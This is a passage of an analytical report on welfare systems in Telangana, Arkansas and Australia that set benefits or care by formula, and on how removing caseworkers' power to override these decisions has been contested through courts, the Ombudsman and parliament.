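
### A larger system in 2026

In May 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered officials to create a Unified Card recording every benefit a person receives. New Kerala's *Telangana CM Orders Unified Card for All Welfare Benefits Tracking* (2026) reports that the card would draw on an AI-based profiling system containing survey data on caste and employment, as well as health records. Revanth Reddy wanted AI to remove duplicate benefits, reduce delays and "eliminate human interface".

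One proposed use would send death certificates automatically to the pensions database. That could prevent payments to the dead, but Rebelo describes how a similar database in the state of Haryana marked living people as dead and cut off their benefits. South First reports that rights groups have asked Telangana to drop the Unified Card, partly because it would remove human oversight. The government won an election with a promise of more ration cards, but it also wanted fewer people involved in welfare decisions.

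In August the state began issuing new ration cards with QR codes to 10.5 million families, as Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026) reports. Cardholders also had to complete an electronic identity check to keep receiving food without interruption.

In November, the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that the central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders across India, after a study found car owners and government employees receiving free grain. The Department of Food and Public Distribution told parliament that Punjab, in an existing national exercise, deleted flagged beneficiaries only after field checks. Telangana's rules also required physical checks, but no official visited Bee's home.

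## Care levels set by formula: Arkansas in 2016 and Australia since 2025

In Telangana, Bismillah Bee waited for a home visit that never happened. In Arkansas and Australia, a trained assessor did meet each person, or at least spoke to them by phone, but a formula then set the amount of care. A common proposal for keeping automated decisions safe is to have "a human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. Both systems had one, but the assessors could not override the formula.

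### Nurses and the Arkansas formula

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and older people on low incomes wash, dress and eat at home, so they don't have to move into a nursing home. Until January 2016, a state nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. After that, the nurses still visited, but they filled in a standard questionnaire, and a formula used some of the answers to put the person into one of about two dozen groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not change.

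Colin Lecher described the results for The Verge in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The new assessment cut help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The state said that other people had gained hours. It defended the formula by arguing that nurses had given similar people different amounts of help, and Australia's health department now defends its own tool in much the same way.

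Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours of care, and the lawsuit exposed mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. A nurse who knew her clients might well have noticed that someone with cerebral palsy had been given too little help, and under the old system she would have fixed it during the visit.

The courts stopped the formula on narrow grounds. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the formula until it had followed the correct procedure. Neither ruling required a human to decide how many hours of care a person received. In 2019 the state moved to a new assessment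 by a contractor, and nurses worked out each person's hours from a table of standard times for each task. After three years the nurses had regained part of their old role, but the state still did not rely on their judgment as it had before.

### From answers to a level of care

Australia adopted the same basic design for a much larger group of people. Support at Home, which pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing for older people living at home, began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. Assessors evaluate each applicant with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long digital questionnaire. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) says that non-clinical assessors can do home support assessments, while clinical assessors can also do comprehensive ones. They record the answers online, in an app or on paper.

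Two algorithms then process the answers. The first assigns a funding class. When the programme began, there were eight classes for ongoing care, worth from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. The second assigns a priority, from urgent to standard, which determines how long the person waits for the money. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm". This means it applies fixed rules that people wrote, as Michigan's fraud software did, and is much simpler than current AI.

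The priority can matter as much as the funding. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) gives the government's figures.

| Priority | Earlier wait for funding | Wait at 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Not given | Up to 1 month |
| Medium | 8–9 months | 5–6 months |
| Standard | Up to 11 months | 7–8 months |

If the algorithm rates an urgent case as medium, the person waits at least four months longer. That is a large part of the time left to someone with motor neurone disease, who will probably die within a few years of diagnosis and may lose the use of her hands much sooner.

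Assessors can use free-text boxes to describe anything the questions miss. But Julia Atkinson, an official who helps run the programme, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the algorithm doesn't use this text, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The text helps the assessor write a support plan afterwards.

A formula can leave out how an assessor expects a person's needs to change. In a simplified example, a formula scores five daily tasks from 0 (no help needed) to 3 (full help needed) and gives the higher funding class to anyone with a total of 8 or more. A man with long-standing arthritis scores 2 for washing, dressing and cooking and 1 for walking and eating, which makes 8. A woman newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease has the same scores except for a 1 for cooking, so her total of 7 puts her in the lower class. The assessor expects her to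 need help with everything by the end of the year and writes this in a free-text box, but the formula doesn't count it. The assessor can either record a higher score for cooking than she believes is true or leave the woman in the wrong class.

The real tool has far more questions, and its designers could add one about how fast a disease progresses. But somebody has to think of each question in advance. Assessors use the free-text boxes for the situations that Lipsky thought too complicated for a programmed format.

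### How the override disappeared

Earlier versions of the tool had an override. The department began work on prototypes in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department also promised assessors this power in early guidance.

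Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the April hearing that the government had dropped it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Asked who had made the decision, he said it was "made by government". Liao reports that officials had not consulted care providers or groups representing older people beforehand. On 14 October 2025, 18 days before the programme was to start, officials circulated "dot points on override", marked as highly important, according to emails released under freedom of information law in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

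The government deliberately removed the assessors' power to override the formula about a year and a half before the launch. They did not lose it because the software had grown too complex for them. No public document gives the full reasons, but the timing suggests the motive was money. An override lets each assessor commit public funds on her own judgment. Without it, the government can predict its spending and adjust it by changing the formula's rules.

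The Inspector-General of Aged Care monitors the whole aged care system. Her submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), accepts that the IAT was meant to make assessments consistent, but argues that it and other features of the programme "also operate as mechanisms for rationing access". If she is right, the results are closer to what those in charge wanted than Robodebt's were, and to that extent the case is a political choice that voters can punish.

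The department has defended the preparation for the launch by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Yet Liao cites evidence given in the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. Both can be true, because trying out questions on people is different from letting a formula decide their funding with nobody able to correct it.

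### What is left for the assessor

An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, though assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. At the April hearing David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what purpose the assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, served if she could not change the result. Atkinson replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool correctly. The Medical Republic quotes her as saying, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm."

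The delegate is legally responsible for the outcome and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, but cannot say that the funding is wrong for that person. Assessors also do useful work by writing the support plan and explaining to people what services they can get, but even a good plan is limited to what the funding class covers.

The officials also could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. If assessors had still been able to override results and record their reasons, the department could have counted the overrides and learned of possible faults in the formula. A cluster of overrides for one disease would have been hard to miss. Removing the power to override took away this early warning as well as a remedy for the individual. In Michigan, warnings from staff may have helped to get the system switched off.

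At a later Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending, Pugh said that assessors still complained, most often about being unable to override a result rather than about the result itself.

Assessors can still influence the funding in one way, by changing the answers. This is legitimate when an answer is wrong, but an assessor could also exaggerate a difficulty to get a person the help she thinks they need, much as Lipsky's front-line workers bent rules they disliked. Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens. If it is common, discretion has survived in a worse form, because the department can't see it and an older person's funding depends on whether their assessor is willing to falsify a record.

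### Reviews that run the tool again

People who disagree with a result can ask the department for an internal review. They made 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao describes this as a nearly sixfold rise, but the new figure covers only about seven months, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold.

| | Around 1 April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
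|---|---|---|
| Requests received | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | Not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not given | 102 |

The June figures give no outcome for 65 finalised reviews. Of the 224 reviews known to have ended in a ruling, 59 per cent changed the decision. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it, so this percentage is not the tool's error rate.

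The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that Pugh told senators assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and only 0.5 per cent of people had asked for a review. That low rate is weak evidence that the results were right, because people seeking home care are often ill, some have dementia, and many don't know what funding class they should have received. The Inspector-General of Aged Care warns that a system based on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, particularly those who lack the confidence or support to go through a formal process. Robodebt also produced few successful appeals compared with the number of false debts.

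Even a successful review has a limited effect, because assessors can correct the information entered into the tool but the algorithm still sets the funding. A review can help someone whose assessor misheard her on the phone, but not someone whose answers were all accurate and whose needs the formula undervalues. This makes The New Daily's complaint that reviewers can only order another assessment by the same system a serious one. The assessor often knows enough to correct the decision, but nobody who deals with the case has the power to do so.

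### The argument for consistency

The department's best argument is about fairness. In his opening statement at the April hearing, Pugh said that assessors' wide discretion under the old system had often led to very different outcomes for people with similar needs, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Older people's needs probably do not differ that much between regions. Pugh also argued that some people had received more funding than they needed and that A$4 billion in unspent money had built up in the old programme.

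These are real faults in human judgment, and a person could miss out because her assessor was strict. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave funding unspent when they can't find a carer. A formula guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same result, and two assessors may still record different answers for the same person. Pugh himself said that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it.

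A formula that undervalues a condition will do so in every case. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, which represents specialists in the care of older people, warned ministers in a letter on 1 April 2026 that the tool "insufficiently captures frailty", the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. The society also thought that the tool underestimated sight and hearing problems, missed early signs of poor nutrition and failed to screen properly for elder abuse.

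Nobody has measured how often that happens. Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of wrong results by July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Its members are care providers, who earn more when their clients get more funding, and 150 is tiny beside 212,549. But the industry collected the cases it heard about rather than taking a sample, so they can't show whether errors are common or rare.

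Letting assessors override the tool need not bring back the old differences between regions. The department could require written reasons, compare assessors with one another and investigate those who overrode the tool unusually often. Assessors would need the legal power to override, but also the time and their managers' support to use it. In Telangana, officials could overrule the software but often sided with it anyway.

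### Pressure from February to June

Opposition formed quickly. On 4 November 2025, three days after Support at Home began, the Senate sent the programme to one of its committees for an inquiry (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*). On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in the lower house whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", an allusion to the Robodebt scandal (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). Eleven days later, independent and minor-party members wrote to Rae that many of their constituents were having trouble with the new assessments (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026).

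The most damaging cases involved motor neurone disease. Senator Paul Scarr raised one in March and said in *Senate Speech* that he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the result. That month Rae told a radio interviewer that the tool was "doing a good job". He answered "An algorithm is just a process" when another interviewer pressed him on whether a human could override it.

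The Senate committee questioned officials in Canberra on 1 April (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*). Two weeks later the Commonwealth Ombudsman was looking into the assessments. According to HelloCare (*Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool*, 2026), his office was at first examining only the complaints, not the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity that supports people with motor neurone disease, objected that this risked missing the central problem (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). Two national commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

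The government's first concession was to fund its own inquiry. Pugh told senators at the estimates hearing that the budget included A$18.1 million to "review and refine" the algorithms that set funding and priority. By then the department had contacted the geriatricians but not met them. On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, called this a confession rather than a reform.

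The pathway helped people with one well-known disease that had an effective charity behind it, but not someone whose rare condition progresses just as fast, or a frail woman with several ordinary ailments. A caseworker with discretion can make an exception for one person, but without one, each exception needs a campaign and an announcement by a minister.

### A vote in the Senate and none in the House

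Ruston's Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill went much further. It would let qualified assessors change a result that was wrong in their clinical judgment. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and anyone who believed the tool had produced the wrong result for them since 1 November 2025 could have a new assessment.

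The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, eight months after the launch. The conservative Coalition, the Greens and Pocock had co-sponsored it, and Labor, which governs but lacks a Senate majority, opposed it. That morning the government announced its own changes, which the Australian Greens dismissed in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) as an override for "outlier" cases only. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae planned to develop the new mechanism over the winter.

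The bill cannot become law without the support of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and shut down debate on it in August. Anita Green, a Labor senator, had explained the government's objection in July, saying that a broad, "unfettered discretion" for assessors would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care. The government could also point to shorter waiting times, but these probably had more to do with the 83,000 extra places it had released in 2025–26 and another 32,000 for the following year than with the algorithm.

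The parties had changed sides since Robodebt. The Coalition, which had run that scheme and attacked its critics, now wanted to give decisions back to people. Labor, which had promised the Royal Commission into Robodebt, was defending a formula that its own officials could not overrule. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a party's view of automated decisions depends a good deal on whether it is in government and has to fund them.

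The response was quick because most Australians have an older relative or expect to need care themselves, whereas few expected to receive a Robodebt notice. Care providers and doctors' organisations also supported the claimants, and journalists and politicians had learned from Robodebt what to look for. All of this is explicit control, and it was enough to win a majority in one house of parliament. It failed in the other because the elected government held a majority of seats there and refused. Parliaments ordinarily work this way, so the failure can be explained without a theory about AI.

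Under the old system, however, an assessor who thought someone needed more help could usually act on that view herself, even if the minister disagreed. Once the government removed her discretion, the same correction depended on the minister changing his mind or losing a vote. The public kept its political influence over the programme but lost thousands of small, local opportunities to correct mistakes.

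### The Ombudsman's report and the route planned for 2027

The government's alternative would legally allow disputed results to be sent to the System Governor, who could change them in "extenuating circumstances". The Aged Care Act gives that role to the head of the department. The change is part of a bill named for a new Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander aged care commissioner "and other measures", which ARIIA's *Aged care legislation amendment* (2026) describes. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints about aged care, called the idea "a sensible approach". But its chief executive, Craig Gear, said the government still had to clarify how people could appeal, and he wanted independent advocates to take part.

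The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after it began using the algorithm. The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department's administration of the assessment system unreasonable. He said the public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers produced results, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". He welcomed the October publication but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

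He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. The government had said publicly that it accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, then launched a large automated system without meeting these two.

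The Ombudsman pointed out that the department's trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The report therefore provides strong evidence about recourse but little about accuracy.

The Ombudsman still did better than in 2017, when officials misled the office and it reported that Robodebt's debts were accurate. This time he reached a critical finding in about six months, within a year of the launch. He recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests, which is close to what the Senate had voted for. But an Ombudsman can only recommend. The department "noted" the proposal, which commits it to nothing, and referred to its narrower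 plan for complex cases.

The Senate committee was due to report on 24 November, just over a year after its inquiry began. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and the review's report is due in parliament in the first half of 2027.

The government expects the new route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, fourteen months after the launch. Its value will depend on how the department defines "exceptional" and how quickly it decides cases. If the department approves most cases within days, the route could give people much of what an override would. But if decisions are slow, people whose assessors can see that they need more help will have to wait for approval from someone at the department who has never met them.

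## Australia after Robodebt: disability plans and benefit penalties

Australia is a good test of whether a reversal lasts, because few governments have investigated their own scandals as thoroughly as it investigated Robodebt. Yet its new way of funding disability support will again leave officials unable to change a figure. In late October 2026 the government also resumed the most severe penalties in an automated system for jobseekers, after the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that earlier benefit cancellations under that system were unlawful.

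### How the new disability budgets work

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of about 774,000 people with permanent and significant disabilities, each of whom has a plan with a budget. Computer tools now help draft and cost these plans, and staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency can amend a draft before approving it. Staff will lose that power under a new model, according to *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), a Guardian report on a staff briefing.

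The new process has four steps.

1. An assessor talks to the person about the support they need and completes a questionnaire about their circumstances.
2. The assessor enters the answers into I-CAN version 6, an assessment tool developed by the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies.
3. A budget method, which the minister sets in legal rules, converts the results into a sum of money.
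4. An official called a delegate accepts the assessment or asks for another one.

A director at the agency told the briefing in November 2025 that the resulting budget was "not a recommendation". A delegate who thinks the amount is too low for the person can only ask whether the assessment was done properly.

Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's official guide to that year's disability bill, shows that I-CAN measures needs without reference to what the NDIS funds. The budget method therefore matters at least as much as I-CAN, although people often describe I-CAN as the program that sets the budget. The method can cap spending on a type of support, such as home modifications, and can allow less for a support than it costs. A minister makes and publishes these choices about money, and voters can hold the minister responsible for them.

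The agency says the process is not automated, because a trained assessor conducts the interview. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) makes the same argument in talking points it released, which include a prepared answer to comparisons with Robodebt. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, reply that a person's involvement makes a system less automated "only if the human has real power over the outcome". They work at the Human Technology Institute, a university centre in Sydney that campaigns for tighter rules on automation. Their description is more useful here because, even if the interview is conducted entirely by people, nobody taking part can change how the method uses the answers.

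The government has serious reasons for the change. The NDIS has no standard way of recording what support a person needs, so people with similar disabilities can get very different budgets. Many people also pay for medical reports to support their claims, which favours those who can afford them. An independent review in 2023 recommended a more consistent assessment, and one staff member at the briefing welcomed the new model for that reason.

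The new planning system is also part of an effort to spend less on the NDIS, though a uniform method could in principle be generous. NDIS spending grew by 22 per cent in 2022–23 and by 11.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government expects its wider changes to the scheme, which include tighter eligibility and cuts to some supports, to reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years. An agency executive told senators that the agency's modelling showed the new planning system would save money.

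Critics worry most about needs that the assessment misses. Managers said at the briefing that staff would not have to consider a participant's independent medical evidence, and that it would be "highly desirable but not mandatory" for assessors to have a background in a health profession such as physiotherapy. One staff member foresaw "shortfalls" if the assessment missed a need and nobody had to look at other evidence. Sian Thomas, a lawyer for NDIS participants, says in *‘Nightmare scenario for disabled people’* (Lyons, 2025) that the system already relies on automation that sends her clients to the tribunal for basic support, and that the new model would take this further.

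A joint parliamentary committee has recommended extensive testing of I-CAN on people with a broad range of disabilities, according to Libby Coker, a federal member of parliament. It also wanted participants to see a draft plan before the agency finalised it. There is still time for this because the agency, which had planned to begin in mid-2026, will now start on 1 April 2027, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group People with Disability Australia (PWDA). Participants will move across gradually until the end of 2030.

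### What the tribunal can still change

Until now, a participant who disagreed with a plan could go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which could rewrite it. In the year to June 2025 people brought 7,132 such cases, 76 per cent more than the year before, and the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of them. People who sought review probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, but outside review still made a difference to thousands of people.

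On 4 December 2025, senators questioned officials about what would replace this. CathNews (2025), summarising a Guardian report, says that after repeated questions Matthew Swainson, a deputy head of the agency, confirmed that participants would no longer be able to appeal to the tribunal against their total funding. If the tribunal found a plan wrong, it could send the plan back for another assessment but could not change the amount. A health department official said that parliament had already allowed this in a 2024 law.

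A month later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told participants in a fact sheet, *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), that they would keep their review rights and that the tribunal's role would not change. Both accounts are accurate, but the fact sheet is easy to misread. The tribunal still takes the place of the delegate who made the original decision and has the same powers, but the delegate can no longer choose an amount, so the tribunal can't either.

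Suppose the budget method allows A$30,000 a year for a moderate need for personal care and A$45,000 for a high need (both figures are invented). A woman with multiple sclerosis is assessed as having a moderate need, but her care costs A$38,000 a year.

| What she shows the tribunal | What the tribunal can do | Her budget |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate misapplied the method | Apply it correctly | Whatever the method gives |
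| The assessment missed her need for help at night | Arrange a new assessment | A$45,000 if the new result is "high" |
| The assessment is right, but A$30,000 won't pay for her care | Nothing about the amount | A$30,000 |

Under the old system, the tribunal could have given her A$38,000 in the last of these situations. Now it can't, even if the whole panel agrees that she needs the money. If she asks for a new assessment, it may reduce her budget.

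A manager told staff that the agency itself had to carry out the new assessment. The 2026 Act also allows a consultant whom the agency engages, or anyone the rules name, to do it, but not just any independent expert. George Taleporos, who chairs the campaign group Every Australian Counts, objects that the system stops being fair if only the agency may reassess a plan that the tribunal has found to be wrong.

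People who challenge a budget set by the new method will have weaker protection than Robodebt's victims had. As a tribunal member, Terry Carney could reject income averaging because no law authorised it. Tribunal members will have to apply the new budget method even if they think the result is absurd, because the method is part of the law. A court could still decide whether the minister made the rules lawfully, but that would take the kind of test case that Robodebt's victims waited years for.

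### What the 2026 Act lets a computer decide

The amending Act received assent on 20 August 2026, and its automation provisions took effect a week later. They allow the agency's chief executive to use computer programs to make decisions that the chief executive could otherwise make in person. For now, this covers payment claims, price limits and parts of existing plans. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, too many for any organisation to check by hand. It already processes many of them by computer, so the Act partly gives legal authority to an existing practice.

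The more disputed provisions concern judgment. Brennan and colleagues believe that no earlier Australian law had expressly allowed a computer to exercise discretion. According to PWDA, the government responds that matters requiring judgment must go to a person. The memorandum, however, lets a program decide some of these matters, provided the judgment would always come out the same way. The chief executive must write out the circumstances in which this is true, and they must be objective enough for a program to detect. The program could, for example, approve a cheap item of equipment that is on an agreed list and fits the disabled person's plan. It must refer all other cases to a person.

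| Question | Position under the Act, according to the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Must the agency publish its automated arrangements in advance? | It must publish the proposed instructions for decisions involving judgment seven days before the chief executive makes them. For other arrangements it must publish a statement, with no notice period. |
| Is there a right to review by a person? | There is no new one. Where people could already seek review of a decision, they still can, whoever or whatever made it. |
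| Can front-line staff replace a wrong result? | Not under the new power to substitute a decision, which only the chief executive may use. |
| Must the agency tell people that a computer decided? | Yes, if the law already required a notice of that decision. A failure to do so does not make the decision invalid. |

Parliament added the seven-day rule after a Senate committee heard concerns about transparency. The rule gives disability groups a chance to spot a bad instruction before it takes effect, but a week is short and the chief executive doesn't have to respond to objections. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the Senate's amendments of 18 August and lists none on automation.

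The chief executive can substitute a new decision for the computer's, which the government presents as an important safeguard. But if just one claim in 10,000 went wrong, one person would have 66 to correct every day. Brennan and colleagues point out that the chief executive doesn't have to consider every request, and they wanted ordinary staff to have the power instead. They also feared that giving it to the chief executive might block internal review, since officials normally can't review their own decisions. The memorandum largely resolves this worry, because it lets the chief executive review a decision that a computer made in the chief executive's name.

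The Act doesn't yet authorise a computer to make the new budget decisions. The government left them out because it was still designing the process, but the minister can add them later through an instrument that parliament can reject. The agency may not need this permission. According to the memorandum, a program generally needs no special authority if it only assists a human decision-maker, for example by doing calculations. A delegate will formally approve each new plan, so the agency could argue that the budget calculation only assists the delegate. In that case, the Act's duties to publish instructions and tell people about the computer might not apply to the calculation that matters most to them. It seems odd to say that a program only assists an official who can't depart from its result, and a court may eventually have to decide whether it does.

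All of this happened in public. The Senate committee had received more than 4,000 submissions by early June. The Australian Psychological Society's *NDIS Bill passing the Senate* reports that the majority's only recommendation was to pass the bill, while the Greens and David Pocock dissented. SBS reports that the bill was stuck in the Senate and that each day of delay reduced the government's promised savings. Labor then passed it in a deal with the Coalition. Pocock still considered the automation provisions unacceptable when the bill passed, according to Ability News' *The end of the NDIS*.

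Less than two months earlier, the Coalition had voted with the Greens and Pocock to let aged-care assessors override their formula, but its support for human judgment evidently did not extend to blocking the disability bill. This fits well with the rival reading, in which elected politicians heard the objections, weighed them against a large saving and chose the saving. As in aged care, though, their choice also removes an official's power to correct a mistake immediately.

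### Penalties for jobseekers

Australia's unemployment payments come with conditions, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018 the government has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a points system run largely by computer. If a jobseeker misses an appointment without an accepted reason, the system can suspend her payment until she gets back in touch and does what was required. She then normally receives the missing money, but even a few days' delay can matter to someone with rent due.

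She may also receive a demerit. After five demerits within six months, and checks on whether the requirements suit her, she enters a penalty phase. The first failure in that phase costs her one week's payment, and the second costs her two weeks' payment. After the third, the government cancels the payment and she must wait four weeks before she can receive it again. The designers wanted to apply the same scale to everyone and reserve the heaviest penalties for people who repeatedly failed to meet their obligations without good reason.

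In 2022 parliament changed the law so that cancellation was no longer automatic and officials had discretion to consider a person's circumstances. But the employment department did not change the system to match, which went on cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion. Almost 1,000 people lost their payments this way over about two years. In August 2025 a Commonwealth Ombudsman report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't" found that these cancellations were not lawful.

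This case affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but it is better evidence of human judgment being displaced. Parliament had deliberately put that judgment back into a decision, but the old software kept it out, so jobseekers did not get the protection parliament had voted for. The cause may be ordinary neglect by officials rather than anything about the software itself.

The department stopped these cancellations in 2024 because of doubts about whether they were lawful, but it continued to suspend payments. Brennan and colleagues report that the 2026 budget listed the framework as an "unquantifiable liability", meaning the government might owe money because of it but could not estimate how much. The most severe penalties returned in late October 2026, after a halt of about two years, with the basic design intact. Whether they are now lawful depends on whether an official actually considers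 each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, rather than just clicking "confirm" on a screen.

Parliament changed the law for jobseekers, but officials failed to change the software to match. For disabled people, the government instead changed the law to suit the way it wanted to calculate budgets. This second approach is more honest than Robodebt was, but much harder to challenge in court.

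### The general law that has yet to arrive

The Robodebt Royal Commission proposed a legal framework for automated decisions, which would settle these questions across programmes instead of one at a time. The government began consulting on such a framework in late 2024. Brennan and colleagues complained in May 2026 that the government had still not published any conclusions.

Meanwhile, parliament had been authorising decisions by computer one law at a time. By 2024 there were 46 such provisions, many with no safeguards. A general law could require all agencies to meet the same standards before they start using a system. The government moved towards one in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, but it remains a proposal. The disability provisions, which such a law might have restricted, took effect in August 2026.

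The public sector union called for a pause in September. Its members have a direct interest, since automation can eliminate their jobs, but they also include many of the people who would notice a wrong result first. Brennan and colleagues argue that staff who can't change decisions gradually lose the knowledge they would need to question them. The disempowerment argument predicts this loss of skill, but no one has yet measured whether it has happened at the disability agency.

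A general law would help most with errors that have not become scandals. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit estimating that the system that calculates Australia's age pension underpaid pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion over three years. Some of that may reflect out-of-date information about people's finances rather than faulty software. A duty to test systems and publish their error rates would make the cause easier to identify, and pensioners would not have to wait for a journalist or a test case. A general law would do less for a woman whose disability budget is too small, because the law that sets her budget would still prevent the official from increasing it.

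## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Five of the seven systems in this table stopped, at least for a time, but no election stopped any of them. The table leaves out Australia's new disability budgets because they don't start until April 2027.

| Case | Who chose the policy | What the software decided | What human review could change | What forced the halt | Time to halt | Reversal reached |
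|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment fraud | The governor approved the purchase; the agency wrote the rules | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | Judges could cancel one finding at a time, usually only if the claimant appealed within 30 days | A federal lawsuit, newspaper reports and staff warnings | 22 months | Halt, repair for a minority, some reform |
| Australia, Robodebt | Officials designed it; Cabinet approved a proposal that left out averaging | How much a person owed, if she gave no further pay details | A tribunal could cancel one debt at a time | Two Federal Court cases | About 4 years | Halt and repair; reform incomplete |
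| Netherlands, childcare benefit | Parliament and the tax authority | Which applications officials checked, and whose payments stopped meanwhile | Officials could excuse an honest mistake; courts could reduce a repayment but refused until 2019 | Members of parliament, journalists and a change of mind by the highest administrative court | About 7 years | Halt; repair under way; partial reform |
| Telangana, ration cards | The state government | Whether a family matched a record that disqualified it | Officials could overrule a match if they gave reasons and evidence | Nothing; the Supreme Court ordered a recheck | No halt | Partial repair |
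| Arkansas, home care | The state | Hours of help | Nurses could not change the hours | State courts, over faulty public notice | 28 months | Halt; nurses regained part of their role |
| Australia, jobseeker penalties | Parliament restored discretion; the department left the old software running | Whether to cancel a payment | Officials had discretion in law but did not exercise it | The department's own doubts about legality | About 2 years after the law changed | Halt, until the penalties resumed in October 2026 |
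| Australia, aged care at home | The government, which removed the assessors' override | Level of funding and length of wait | Reviewers could correct the answers but not the result | Nothing so far | No halt after 13 months | None; a narrow route for exceptions is due in January 2027 |

### What stopped the systems

How quickly a system was halted depended more on the law than on how many people it harmed. Michigan, Arkansas and the two Australian departments had each broken a legal rule, or probably had, and their systems stopped within about four years. The Dutch parents waited about seven years because the highest administrative court kept ruling that the law required the repayments. Nobody has shown that Australia's aged-care formula is unlawful, so its critics have to change the law, and a Senate vote was not enough to do that. Seven cases, three of them from one country, are too few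 to prove a pattern. But if the pattern holds, a government can protect a harsh formula by putting it into law first, as Australia has done with its disability budgets.

Individual appeals did not stop any of these schemes. Engstrom notes that challenges to single benefit decisions do little to fix faults in the system that produced them, as Robodebt's tribunal rulings show. The successful lawsuits challenged the method itself, in courts whose rulings would apply to everyone.

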